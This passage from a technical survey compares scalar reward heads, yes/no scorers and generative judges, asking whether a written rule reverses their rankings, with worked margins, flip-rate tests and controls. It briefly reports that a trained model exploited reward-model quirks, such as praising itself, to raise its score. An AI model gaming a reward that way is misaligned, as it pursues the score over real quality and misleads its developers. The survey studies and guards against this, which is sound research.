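# Do written rules move the score? Scalar reward models and generative judges compared

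## Scalar reward models, generative judges and written rules

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that language model. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, people or another AI system compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a reward model to those choices. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the trained model drifts from its starting point. No person checks the answers at this stage, so the trained model learns to produce whatever the reward model scores highly.

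The standard behind those scores is hard to inspect or change. A dataset of choices records which answer was chosen, but usually not why. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of online votes in *RLBFF*. On some Reddit forums the top comment is the funniest, while on Stack Exchange's mathematics site it tends to be the most correct. A reward model trained on votes from both learns an unwritten mix of the two standards.

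Different products also need different standards. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a customer service chatbot, which should be brief, with a research assistant, which should give detail. Under the ordinary method, each product needs its own comparisons and its own reward model. This can require a lot of data. *SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta used about 1.4 million human preference annotations for its Llama 2 chat model and collected fresh ones weekly over five rounds. Fresh data matters because a trained model tends to find quirks that raise its score without improving its answers. When Sun and colleagues saw their trained model praising itself at the end of its answers, they wrote a rule against self-praise and gave it to the same reward model.

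A rule here means any criterion that the reward model receives as text. If reward models follow rules, a developer can change the scoring standard by editing a sentence. How a model turns text into a score may affect whether it follows the rules. One example can show the main designs.

### Two answers and two rules

Yu and colleagues use the question "How do I learn Python programming effectively?" as an example in their software documentation. The brief answer is one sentence recommending the official tutorial, daily practice on small projects and a forum for help. The detailed answer is a long numbered plan that starts with the basics of the language. Suppose both are accurate.

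We now add one of two rules, "prefer brevity" or "prefer full detail". The brief answer should score higher than the other answer under the first rule and lower under the second. The question and answers stay the same, so a systematic reversal must come from the rule. All scores below for this example are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

### A linear layer that outputs a number

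The traditional reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the loss

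$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Suppose the brief answer scores 1.2 and the detailed one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model assigns a probability of about 0.69 to the brief answer winning. If the annotator did choose it, the loss is 0.37. If the annotator chose the detailed answer, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

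Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the result of either formula, so the absolute level of a Bradley–Terry score has no meaning. A score of −14.5, an example from Wang and colleagues, is informative only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

The score itself comes from a small addition to a language model. A language model turns the text it receives into a sequence of vectors, called hidden states, and normally uses the last one to predict the next word. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the most common reward model as one that passes this last vector to a linear layer with a single output:

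$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the hidden state at the end of the prompt and answer, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of learned weights and $b$ a constant. This layer is the scalar reward head. In *CRISP* (2026), for instance, the head starts from random weights, and training adjusts it together with the whole language model beneath it. The model generates no text at any point.

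A developer can add a rule to a reward model's input. Sun and colleagues place a line of "Judging Principles" after the user's prompt and the assistant's response, and the reward model computes its score from the whole text. *Omni-Reward* (2025) writes the score as $r(c,x,y)$, where $c$ is the written criterion, and keeps the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged.

For the Python example, the quantity of interest is the margin, the brief answer's score minus the detailed answer's score under a stated rule:

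$$m(c) = r(c,x,y_{\text{brief}}) - r(c,x,y_{\text{detailed}}) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\big(\mathbf{h}_{c,\text{brief}} - \mathbf{h}_{c,\text{detailed}}\big)$$

The constant $b$ cancels and $\mathbf{w}$ is the same under every rule, so a rule can affect the ordering only through the hidden states. To reverse the ordering, it has to change them enough to flip the sign of their difference along $\mathbf{w}$. The architecture permits this but does not guarantee it. If every training pair came without a rule, or with the same one, the loss never rewarded the model for responding to the rule. Adding a rule may then barely change the scores, or may shift both by a similar amount and leave the ordering unchanged.

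### A score from "yes" and "no"

Another option is to leave the language model's ordinary output layer in place and ask it a question. Wang and colleagues show the model the conversation, ask whether the response satisfies a named principle, and instruct it to answer only Yes or No. They do not need the word itself. They take the probabilities that the model assigns to the two words and compute

$$r = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$$

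If the model puts almost all its probability on these two words, this is the log-odds of "yes". A probability of 0.9 gives a score of about 2.2, 0.5 gives zero, and 0.2 gives about −1.4. A score of zero means that "yes" and "no" are equally likely, whereas zero has no such meaning under Bradley–Terry.

A rule for this kind of scorer has to describe a property that a single answer can have, so "prefer brevity" becomes something like "conciseness". The principles in Wang and colleagues' data are mostly short phrases like this, such as "avoidance of repetition". They chose a yes-or-no format partly because annotators struggle to agree on whether an answer is concise or very concise. Two answers that would both get a "yes" can still have different scores, because their underlying probabilities can differ.

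It is tempting to think of this as a different kind of computation from the reward head, but it is nearly the same one. In a standard language model, the output layer gives each word in the vocabulary its own weight vector $\mathbf{u}$ and converts the resulting values into probabilities that sum to one. In the difference of two log-probabilities the normalising term cancels, which leaves (apart from any constant)

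$$\log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no}) = (\mathbf{u}_{\text{yes}} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{no}})^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

A yes/no scorer also applies one fixed direction to the last hidden state, but that direction comes from the "yes" and "no" vectors of a model that has already learned to answer questions. A new reward head starts from random weights and has to learn what its number means. This difference may make it easier for a yes/no scorer to use an unfamiliar rule, though the algebra alone can't show whether it does. The shared use of a fixed direction explains why Wang and colleagues call their yes/no scorer a "scalar" model, a label that other papers reserve for models with a reward head.

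### A written judgement

A generative judge is a language model that receives the rule and the answers, usually writes out some reasoning, and then writes a verdict. Developers extract the reward from that text. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), the judge writes a critique based on the question, the answers and a set of principles. A simple program then extracts a whole-number score from 1 to 10 for each answer from the critique.

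Yu and colleagues' judge receives fixed instructions followed by the principle, the prompt and the candidate answers. The instructions put adherence to the principle above general preferences, but not to the point of endorsing harmful content. The judge writes a short reasoning trace, a score from 1 to 5 for each answer, and a ranking from best to worst. In one of their sample cases, the principle calls for gentle teasing and the user asks for the perfect strategy for stealing a PlayStation. The judge gives a 5 to a playful answer that ends by discouraging theft. A sober refusal that lists legal ways to get a console would rank well above 1 by many standards, but the judge gives it a 1 and records the lack of humour as the reason in its trace.

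Given the Python answers and the rule "prefer brevity", such a judge might write that the single sentence covers the essentials while the numbered plan is far longer than the user needs, and score the answers 5 and 2. Under "prefer full detail", it might write that the single sentence leaves out the order of topics, and score the answers 2 and 5. The table shows the example for all three designs.

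| Scorer | Text that goes in | What the model computes | Brief and detailed scores, "prefer brevity" | Brief and detailed scores, "prefer full detail" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward head | Question, one answer, rule | Weighted sum of the last hidden state | 1.2 and 0.4 | −0.3 and 0.9 |
| Yes/no scorer | Question, one answer, "does it satisfy this rule?" | log p(yes) − log p(no) | 2.2 and −1.4 | −0.8 and 2.9 |
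| Generative judge | Rule, question, both answers | Reasoning, then scores written as text | 5 and 2 | 2 and 5 |

The rows use unrelated scales, so only the ordering within a cell can be compared across rows. A judge's whole-number scores can tie, which rarely happens with the other two designs. Because a judge usually samples its words at random, a second run on the same input can produce different reasoning and a different score. Liu and colleagues use this variation by running the judge several times and adding up the scores.

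### One answer, two answers or a list

Reward models also differ in how many answers they consider at once. Pointwise scoring gives each answer its own score. Pairwise scoring compares two answers and picks the better one. Listwise scoring scores or ranks a whole set of answers in one pass.

A reward head trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns from pairs of answers, but it is a pointwise scorer because the finished model assigns a number to any single answer (*Probing Preference Representations*, 2025). The yes/no scorer is pointwise too. Generative judges come in every form. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies pairwise judges, which receive a question with answers A and B, write a critique of both, and then choose A or B.

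These choices affect how much compute training takes, because many current methods sample a group of answers to each prompt and compare them. With ten answers, pointwise scoring takes ten calls to the reward model. Comparing every pair takes 45, since the number of pairs among $n$ answers is $n(n-1)/2$. Listwise scoring takes one call, although that call processes all ten answers.

These choices can also affect how answers are ranked. Numerical scores always give a consistent ranking, apart from ties, but pairwise verdicts can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A pairwise judge may also favour whichever answer comes first, so careful evaluators run each pair in both orders. When a judge scores several answers in a list, the score of one can depend on the others.

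### Differences that usually come together

If a generative judge follows the rule "prefer brevity" and a scalar reward model does not, the judge's written reasoning could explain the gap, but so could other differences that probably exist between the two models. The judge generates text, while the reward model outputs a number from a linear layer. The judge may also have trained on many different rules, and the reward model on comparisons that came with no rule.

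Yu and colleagues' benchmark for rule-following compares models that differ in several ways at once. Its scalar models learned from ordinary preference data, score each answer separately and produce no text. The RewardAnything judge was trained on 150 different rules, writes out its reasoning and ranks all the answers together. Comparing them helps someone choose a model to download, but a developer can't tell from the results which of these differences to copy.

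These features can be separated. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on varied rules and had it output a score with no written reasoning. *RLBFF* presents two scorers that use the same yes/no formula and learned from the same collection of principles. One answers immediately, and the other reasons in writing first. Comparing them comes much closer to isolating the effect of reasoning, but they start from different language models, and only the reasoning version was trained by reinforcement learning. The following sections therefore treat output form, written reasoning and the variety of training rules as separate questions, as far as the experiments allow.

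### What counts as following a rule

In the Python example, a reward model follows both rules if

$$m(\text{prefer brevity}) > 0 > m(\text{prefer full detail})$$

A model follows a written rule only if the rule changes its scores and the answer that fits the rule scores higher. Reward models have a default preference, the ordering they give without a rule, and it often favours longer answers. A model with that default can rank answers correctly under "prefer full detail" without using the rule. A rule can also change the scores without changing the ranking. If "prefer brevity" moves the margin (the brief answer's score minus the detailed answer's) from −1.0 to −0.3, the detailed answer still scores higher and training still favours it. Tests of rule-following therefore measure how often the ranking reverses, for example with a flip rate, as well as accuracy.

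The choice of opposite needs some care too. Sun and colleagues trained their reward model on negated versions of its rules, but the negation of their "Concise" principle is an instruction to avoid addressing the question directly, which neither of the Python answers does. "Prefer full detail" is a better opposite of "prefer brevity" because it should reverse the ranking of the two answers.

A developer who edits a rule will often write one that was not in the reward model's training data. Success on rules from the training data could mean that the model learned a separate habit for each of them. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 rules and kept 50 out of training for their benchmark. Each design should be judged by whether supplying a rule absent from training changes the ordering of answers as the rule's wording requires.

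## How to test whether a rule changes the score

To see when a rule's effect on the scores also changes the ranking, let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the rule and $y$ the answer, and write the score as a sum:

$$r(x,z,y) = a(x,z) + b(x,y) + c(x,z,y)$$

The term $a$ depends on the rule and shifts the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount. The term $b$ depends on the answer and stays the same when the rule changes. The term $c$ depends on how well the answer fits the rule.

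Any score can be split into these terms in more than one way. A convenient choice is to let $b$ be the score without a rule. For each rule, $a$ is then the average change in score across the candidate answers, and $c$ is each answer's change minus that average.

Take the question about learning Python again, with its brief and detailed answers, and suppose the reward model favours length. The numbers are illustrative.

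| Answer and rule | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, no rule | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Brief, no rule | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Detailed, "prefer brevity" | +1.0 | 3.0 | −0.75 | 3.25 |
| Brief, "prefer brevity" | +1.0 | 1.0 | +0.75 | 2.75 |

The rule raises both scores, and it raises the brief answer's score by much more. The detailed answer still wins.

For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the margin under a rule is

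$$m(z) = r(x,z,y_1) - r(x,z,y_2) = \underbrace{b(x,y_1) - b(x,y_2)}_{m_0} + \underbrace{c(x,z,y_1) - c(x,z,y_2)}_{e(z)}$$

The term $a$ cancels, leaving the default margin $m_0$ and the rule's effect on the margin, $e(z)$, which comes entirely from $c$. If $y_1$ is the detailed answer, the default margin is +2.0, the effect of "prefer brevity" is −1.5, and the margin under the rule is +0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the detailed answer wins falls from 0.88 to 0.62.

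For a generative judge, the margin has to be an average over several runs, with each pair shown in both orders. If the judge only picks A or B, there are no scores to subtract, but the share of runs in which it picks a given answer can be used instead.

### How strong a rule's effect must be

Suppose that rule $z_1$ favours $y_1$ and rule $z_2$ favours $y_2$. The model follows both only if

$$m_0 + e(z_1) > 0 > m_0 + e(z_2)$$

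With a default margin of +2.0, only "prefer brevity" has to reverse the ordering, which requires moving the margin by more than 2.0. If the two rules have equal and opposite effects of size $e$, the ordering reverses only if $e > |m_0|$, where $m_0$ is the default margin.

Testing both rules also helps to separate the rules' effect from the default margin. Suppose the margins are +3.5 under "prefer full detail" and +0.5 under "prefer brevity". Half their difference, 1.5, is the size of the rules' effect, and half their sum, 2.0, is the default margin. This assumes that the two rules are equally strong, which a run without a rule can check. Psychologists have long used the same idea in questionnaires, asking about the same content in both polarities to check whether the response follows the content or the answer word. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this "balanced key" to language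 models and traces it to work by Cronbach in 1946.

The flip rate, the share of cases in which reversing the rule reverses the verdict, therefore depends on the test pairs as well as the model. With a rule effect of 1.5 in each direction, a model reverses its verdict on pairs with default margins of 0.5 and 1.0 but not on pairs with margins of 2.0 and 3.0. A test made of near-ties will give a high flip rate. For models that output numbers, the size of $e(z)$ is also worth reporting.

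Constructing the answers carefully can remove some of the default margin. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) uses a language model to write two versions of a text that express the same ideas but differ in one trait, such as verbosity, so differences in content contribute little to the margin. When the trait is verbosity, a general preference for longer answers would still contribute, since the versions differ in length.

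### Why plain accuracy misleads

Standard tests of reward models measure accuracy, the share of cases in which the model ranks the better answer first. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) does this with new human prompts across skills such as reasoning and safety, and reports that the results correlate highly with the models' usefulness in later training and answer selection. Such a test measures a model's default preference, which many developers want to know, but it can't show whether the model would follow a rule.

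Adding a rule to each test case may not help much. Suppose that the rule-following answer is also the better one by default in 90% of pairs. A model that never sees the rule can then score 90%, and this is the rule-blind baseline. More generally, let $q$ be the baseline, and suppose that a model follows the rule in a share $f$ of cases and falls back on its default preference in the others. Its accuracy $A$ is

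$$A = f + (1-f)\,q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{A-q}{1-q}$$

This is a crude model, but it shows that a high accuracy can mean little. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured the baseline on Preference Bench, which has 1,998 comparisons that each come with a written criterion. Without the criterion, nine models chose the right answer in 80% to 95% of cases. UltraRM, a scalar reward model, went from 88.8% without the criterion to 91.0% with it, which gives an $f$ of only about 0.2. Prometheus-2, a judge whose training data came from the same source as the test, went from 95.0% to 95.1%. The test leaves almost no room for a criterion to help, so this result doesn't show that Prometheus-2 disregards criteria.

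A better test has the model judge each pair of answers twice, under opposed rules that each favour a different answer. A model that ignores the rules gives the same verdict both times, so it is right once and scores 50%. Pitis and colleagues built their reversal data this way. A stricter version gives credit only if both verdicts are right, so a model that ignores the rules scores zero.

| Model | Rule agrees with default in 90% of pairs | Opposed rules, each verdict counted | Opposed rules, both verdicts required |
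|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-blind | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Follows the rules on half the pairs, default on the rest | 95% | 75% | 50% |
| Always follows the rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column clearly separates the rule-blind model from one that follows the rules half the time, while the first column barely distinguishes them. The last column also adds information to the middle one, because a model that gets 80% of single verdicts right can get both right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs.

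Image scorers that predict people's overall preferences fairly well can do much worse when given a specific criterion. For *DyCoRM*, Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected human judgements of image pairs, both overall and under specific criteria such as lighting or composition. In 35.4% of their benchmark cases, the preferred image depends on the criterion. Eight established image scorers agreed with people's overall choice in 64% to 73% of cases, but with their choice under a single criterion in only 48% to 51%. Some of the drop may come from the input format, since Qian and colleagues had to append the criterion to the image prompt, a format these scorers weren't trained on. Human ties also count as a possible outcome, so chance level isn't exactly 50%.

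### Controls

A generative judge can give different verdicts on identical input, so even a reversed verdict may not be due to the rule. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*. They changed only the numbers on a grading scale, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". On a five-point scale, subtracting the new score from 6 converts it back, and the result should match the earlier score if the judge uses the written descriptions.

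When the judges graded summaries twice on the original scale, Gemma 4 31B gave the same grade in 97.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 86.2%. When the scale was reversed, they gave an equivalent grade in 80.8% and 81.9% of cases. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 percentage points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4, although the two judges look equally reliable on the reversed-scale results alone. Kim and colleagues ran every judge at temperature zero, which is meant to remove random sampling, but grades still varied between runs, so that setting is no substitute for repeated runs.

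The same correction applies to changes of verdict:

$$\text{excess flip rate} = \text{flip rate after the change} - \text{flip rate on identical reruns}$$

A scalar reward head samples no text, so it needs this correction much less. The other controls apply to every kind of reward model.

Scoring the answers without a rule gives the default margin and the rule-blind baseline. The same model should score the answers with and without the rule, as Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) recommend in *PReMISE*, a framework for auditing judges and their rubrics. Otherwise, a gap could come from the models' general ability rather than the rule.

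When a judge passes or fails single answers, another useful test is to hide the answer and keep the rule. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a text classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the wording of medical grading criteria alone. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on passes and on fails, was 80% to 88%, against 50% for always predicting the same verdict. The judge's verdicts could still be correct, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others. But the result does mean that the term $a$, which doesn't depend on the answer, can account for much of a judge's apparent success.

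Adding a rule that has no bearing on the difference between two answers should not change the margin between their scores. This control catches models that react to the presence of extra text. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studied judges that read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then label the actions safe or unsafe. Adding version numbers and review notes to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The most affected judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also disagreed with itself in 6.8% of comparisons between identical reruns, so much of its 10.5% may be noise.

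Writing a rule with no content is harder than it seems. Pitis and colleagues tried one that calls for nonsensical answers and random ratings, which should reduce agreement with the original preferences to 50%. On Preference Bench, Prometheus-2 stayed at 87.6%, so the rule seemed to have little effect. The 70B Llama 3 Instruct model fell to 28.9%, probably because it followed the first half of the rule literally and rewarded the less sensible answer.

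One test is to paraphrase the rule, which should leave the verdicts unchanged. Weng and colleagues had three annotators confirm that each rewrite preserved features such as the policy's scope, exceptions and burden of proof. Across four smaller judges, the rewrites changed 1.1% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond the rate at which verdicts change on a rerun. With the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, they changed no more verdicts than a rerun did. Other edits may have larger effects. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) cites a result in which edits that kept a rubric's criteria shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9% in the targeted domains.

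A model that ignores the rule passes the paraphrase test perfectly, so Weng and colleagues also tested a change that should matter, from a strict policy to a lenient one. This changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. No single type of equivalent rewrite had an excess flip rate above 10.4%, so their figures don't support their description of the judges' reactions to meaningful and meaningless changes as comparable in strength. The one-way movement is limited evidence, though, because a uniform shift towards "safe", which belongs to $a$, would produce the same pattern whatever the agents had done.

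**Reversing the rule** is the only control that directly tests whether the rule can overcome the default preference. Testers need to record the direction of each change as well as the number of changes, as a related experiment by Bagaria and colleagues shows. They kept the rule fixed and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in 55.5% of all cases, with 37.7% changing correctly and 17.8% changing the wrong way. A judge that can't tell such answers apart under one rule will also do poorly when the rule is reversed, so this experiment is useful to run first.

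A test can also reverse only some of the examples a model is given. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that takes example comparisons instead of a written rule. The paper's test reverses from 0% to 100% of the examples, in steps of 10%, and checks whether the share of new pairs that follow the reversed preference rises at the same rate. This can reveal a model that responds too weakly or too strongly to the supplied preference.

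**A rule that calls for bad answers** is a severe form of reversal, because the qualities the model favours by default now count against an answer. Pitis and colleagues used a rule that calls for low-quality examples and gives poor answers higher ratings. A model that follows it should mostly disagree with the original preferences. On Preference Bench, GPT-4 Turbo's agreement fell from 85.4% to 30.9%, while that of the 8B Llama 3 Instruct model fell only from 88.3% to 86.5%. A model may fail this test by design, because a developer may limit which rules a judge will follow. Yu and colleagues, for example, instruct their judge not to endorse harmful content.

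### Contradictory and contrary rules

Reversing a rule is less simple when a judge passes or fails one answer at a time. Two rules are contradictory if every answer satisfies exactly one of them, like "mentions a forum" and "does not mention a forum". They are contrary if no answer can satisfy both but an answer can fail both. "Under 50 words" and "over 500 words" are contrary, because an answer of 200 words fails each. If $v$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, correct verdicts satisfy

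$$\text{contradictory: } v(z,y) + v(z',y) = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{contrary: } v(z,y) + v(z',y) \le 1$$

A judge must reverse its verdict on a response only when the second rule contradicts the first, meaning that every response satisfies exactly one of them. If the rules are merely contrary, a response can fail both, so two fails can be correct. Two passes are wrong in either case because no response can satisfy both rules.

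In their reversed-rubric experiment, Bagaria and colleagues used a language model to reverse medical grading criteria, inspected the results by hand, and counted every unchanged verdict as an inconsistency. For answers by Gemma, the judge failed the same answer under both versions in 82.4% of cases and passed it under both in 0.8%. For answers by Llama, it did so in 64.7% and 3.1%. If the reversed criteria were truly contradictory, all of these are errors. But if, for example, "advises seeing a doctor today" had become "advises waiting a month", an answer that never mentions timing would rightly fail both. A judge that fails nearly everything would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from the totals alone whether the judge or the reversed rules are at fault.

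Contradictory rules provide an exact check for a yes/no scorer, because an answer's log-odds scores under the two rules should add up to zero. If the probability that the answer satisfies one rule is 0.9, the probability that it satisfies the other should be 0.1, which gives scores of +2.2 and −2.2. If the scores are +1.2 and −3.2 instead, half their sum is −1.0, which suggests a bias of that size towards the word "no", provided the bias is the same under both wordings. Such a bias can make pass/fail verdicts wrong, but it cancels out when the scorer compares two answers under the same rule.

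Comparisons between answers are also more forgiving because two rules can reverse the ordering without being contradictory. For example, "prefer brevity" and "prefer full detail" reverse it if one answer fits the first rule better and the other fits the second better.

### Rules and cases absent from training

Testers can check whether a model has only learned a separate habit for each training rule by withholding different things from training. The conditions below go roughly from mildest to most severe and use the example of a model that has learned from many comparisons under the rule "prefer brevity".

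The easiest test uses a new prompt with a familiar rule. Success shows that the model has not just memorised particular answers. However, the model may have learned only to favour short answers when the prompt contains the words "prefer brevity", and may be unable to apply other rules.

The next test uses paraphrased rules, such as "don't use more words than you need". If these also change the score, the effect doesn't depend on one exact phrase. A paraphrase that keeps the word "brevity" barely tests this, because the model may be responding to that word. Paraphrases also provide little evidence about rules with a different meaning.

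Success on new rules from the same pool, like Yu and colleagues' 50 withheld rules, shows that the model can apply rules it wasn't trained on. The data has to be split by rule, not by example. Wang and colleagues' dataset contains about 33,000 principles but only 1,414 distinct ones, so splitting the examples at random would probably leave most test principles in the training data too. Even a split by rule can leave near-duplicates on both sides. Rules from one source also tend to share a style and topics, and the model's success may depend on both.

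Testing a model on new kinds of rule removes more of the help it gets from training on similar rules. A tester could train a model only on rules about style, then test it on rules about which facts an answer should include. Wang and colleagues' PrincipleBench, for instance, tests principles about qualities other than correctness. If accuracy on a new kind of rule is well above the rule-blind baseline, that is good evidence that the model uses the rule's meaning. The tester still has to judge how new the kind of rule is.

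For rules that oppose the model's default preference, the tester keeps only pairs in which the model prefers the wrong answer when given no rule. The rule-blind baseline is then zero, and every success means that the rule's effect exceeded the default margin. A model could still succeed by reversing its default preference whenever a rule is unusual, but the irrelevant-rule control would expose this. A familiar rule that opposes a strong default may be harder to follow than an entirely new one that agrees with it, so a good test includes both familiar and new rules on each side of the default.

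The last condition tests several rules with priorities, which Yu and colleagues include in their definition of the task. The simplest version uses two rules that favour different answers and swaps only their priority, which should reverse the ranking of the answers. The tester has to vary the order in which the rules are listed independently of their stated priority, or a model that always follows the first rule will pass.

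A model that judges well under one rule may not judge well under several. When Qian and colleagues left judgements under several criteria out of training, their model's accuracy on single criteria stayed at about 70%, but its accuracy on several together fell from 66.2% to 62.1%. Rules can also affect each other even when they don't conflict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one rule can shift with the other rules it assesses at the same time, even though the answer stays the same. A test with several rules should therefore also score the answer under each rule alone.

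## Scalar reward heads that receive the rule as input

Developers can place a rule before or after the answer in a scalar reward model's input. Sun and colleagues put it after. Pitis and colleagues put it before. Their template starts with a request for the reply that a reasonable human evaluator would score highest under the stated criteria, followed by the criteria, the conversation and the answer. When there is no rule, they leave out the part about criteria.

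The order of the rule and the answer determines which hidden states the rule can influence. These language models work from left to right, so the hidden state at each word depends only on that word and the earlier ones. A rule at the start can influence the hidden states over the whole answer. If the rule comes last, those hidden states are the same under every rule, and the model has to relate the rule to the answer in the few positions that remain. Putting the rule last takes less compute when a developer scores one answer under many rules, because the model can process the answer once and reuse the result.

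### Why ordinary training teaches the head to ignore the rule

Recall that the margin between two answers under a rule $z$ is $m(z) = m_0 + e(z)$, the default margin plus the rule's effect. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison that $y_1$ wins is $\ell(m) = \log(1 + e^{-m})$. Suppose that the training data show the same pair under $k$ different rules and that $y_1$ wins every time. Since $\ell$ is a convex function,

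$$\ell\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} m(z_i)\Big) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell\big(m(z_i)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the average loss of a model whose margin varies with the rule. The left-hand side is the loss of a model that gives the pair the average of those margins under every rule. So for any model that uses the rules, some model that ignores them fits these data at least as well, and raising $m_0$ brings that model's loss arbitrarily close to zero.

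Training also tends to favour the solution that ignores the rule once that solution has started to form. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$, and it scales the updates to both the default margin $m_0$ and the rule's effect $e(z)$. Its size is 0.5 at a margin of zero but only 0.018 at a margin of 4, so once the default margin has grown, training barely changes the rule's effect.

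*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that takes its score from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 instead of a reward head. Its prompt has a slot for criteria, but the slot holds one fixed text for general data and another for role-play, so the model never trains on a pair whose label changes with the criteria.

Now suppose that the data contain balanced reversals: $y_1$ wins under rule $z_1$, and $y_2$ wins under rule $z_2$. A rule-blind model has the same margin $m_0$ both times, and its average loss is

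$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\ell(m_0) + \ell(-m_0)\big] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big[\sigma(m_0)\,(1-\sigma(m_0))\big] \;\ge\; -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{4} = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

because $p(1-p)$ is never more than a quarter. The best that such a model can do is to set $m_0$ to zero, which amounts to tossing a coin. To get below $\log 2$, the two rules must have different effects on the margin, so the head has to use the rule.

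Reversals also penalize a strong default preference. If each rule moves the margin by 2.0 in its own direction, the average loss is 0.13 when the default margin is zero and 0.36 when it is 2.0.

Most data with rules probably lie between these extremes. If $y_1$ wins under a share $q$ of the rules, the lowest loss a model can reach without seeing the rule is $-q\log q - (1-q)\log(1-q)$. At $q = 0.9$ this is 0.33, so reading the rule can reduce the loss by a little under half as much as it could with balanced reversals.

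The argument shows that the model must use something in the added text, but not that it must use the text's meaning. A model could match words in the rule with words in the answers, or memorise which answer was preferred under each rule. Only tests on new rules and new answers can exclude these possibilities.

### Training on stated and negated principles

SALMON, the 2023 system by Sun and colleagues, is an early scalar reward model built to take instructions, and its training labels depend on the rules. A language model generates two answers to each prompt, then compares them under one principle at a time. Its preference score is the log-probability of choosing answer A minus that of choosing answer B, averaged over both orders of the answers. For each training example, Sun and colleagues draw a random subset of the principles and negate some of them. The label comes from the principle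 with the largest gap in preference.

Suppose the scores are +0.4 for conciseness, −1.5 for honesty and +0.2 for ethics, where a positive score favours A. Honesty has the largest score in absolute value, so B wins. A wins instead if the honesty principle is negated and its score changes sign, or if the subset leaves honesty out. The same two answers can thus have either label, depending on the principles given with them. How well a model can still fit the labels while ignoring the principles depends on how often the labels reverse.

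When principles are combined this way, the input lists several but the label follows only one, and nothing in the text indicates which. The model has to learn the convention that the strongest preference prevails. That convention would be unhelpful to a developer who wants a mild rule to take priority over a strong one.

When Sun and colleagues used the reward model to train a chat assistant, they changed the set of principles and sampled three for each prompt. They sampled the ethical principle more often for prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Besides the rule against self-praise, they wrote rules against general advice that avoids a concrete solution and against unnecessary teaching, such as extra examples after a solved maths problem. They describe these rules as markedly effective.

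The assistant's score on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4, rose from 6.91 to 7.37 during this training. This is weak evidence of rule-following, because a reward model that favours good answers in general could produce the same gain, and the reward also included bonuses for length and for multilingual answers. Sun and colleagues report that different principles produced assistants that were more helpful, more honest or more harmless. This is more direct evidence, but it still measures the assistant's behaviour rather than how often reversing a principle reverses the reward model's ranking.

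### Choosing a context and judging within it

Pitis and colleagues measured the ranking directly in 2024. They started from the premise that people often disagree about which of two answers is better, with agreement as low as about 65%, and that much of the disagreement comes from unstated assumptions. For example, a doctor and a patient may want different answers to the same medical question. Pitis and colleagues call the missing information the context, which can be a rule, a description of the situation or a profile of the user.

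They split a reward model's error into two parts. Let $p(z)$ be the probability that context $z$ applies to a prompt and $m^*(z)$ the true margin between two answers in that context. Let $\hat p(z)$ and $m(z)$ be the model's estimates. If the true overall margin is the average over contexts, then

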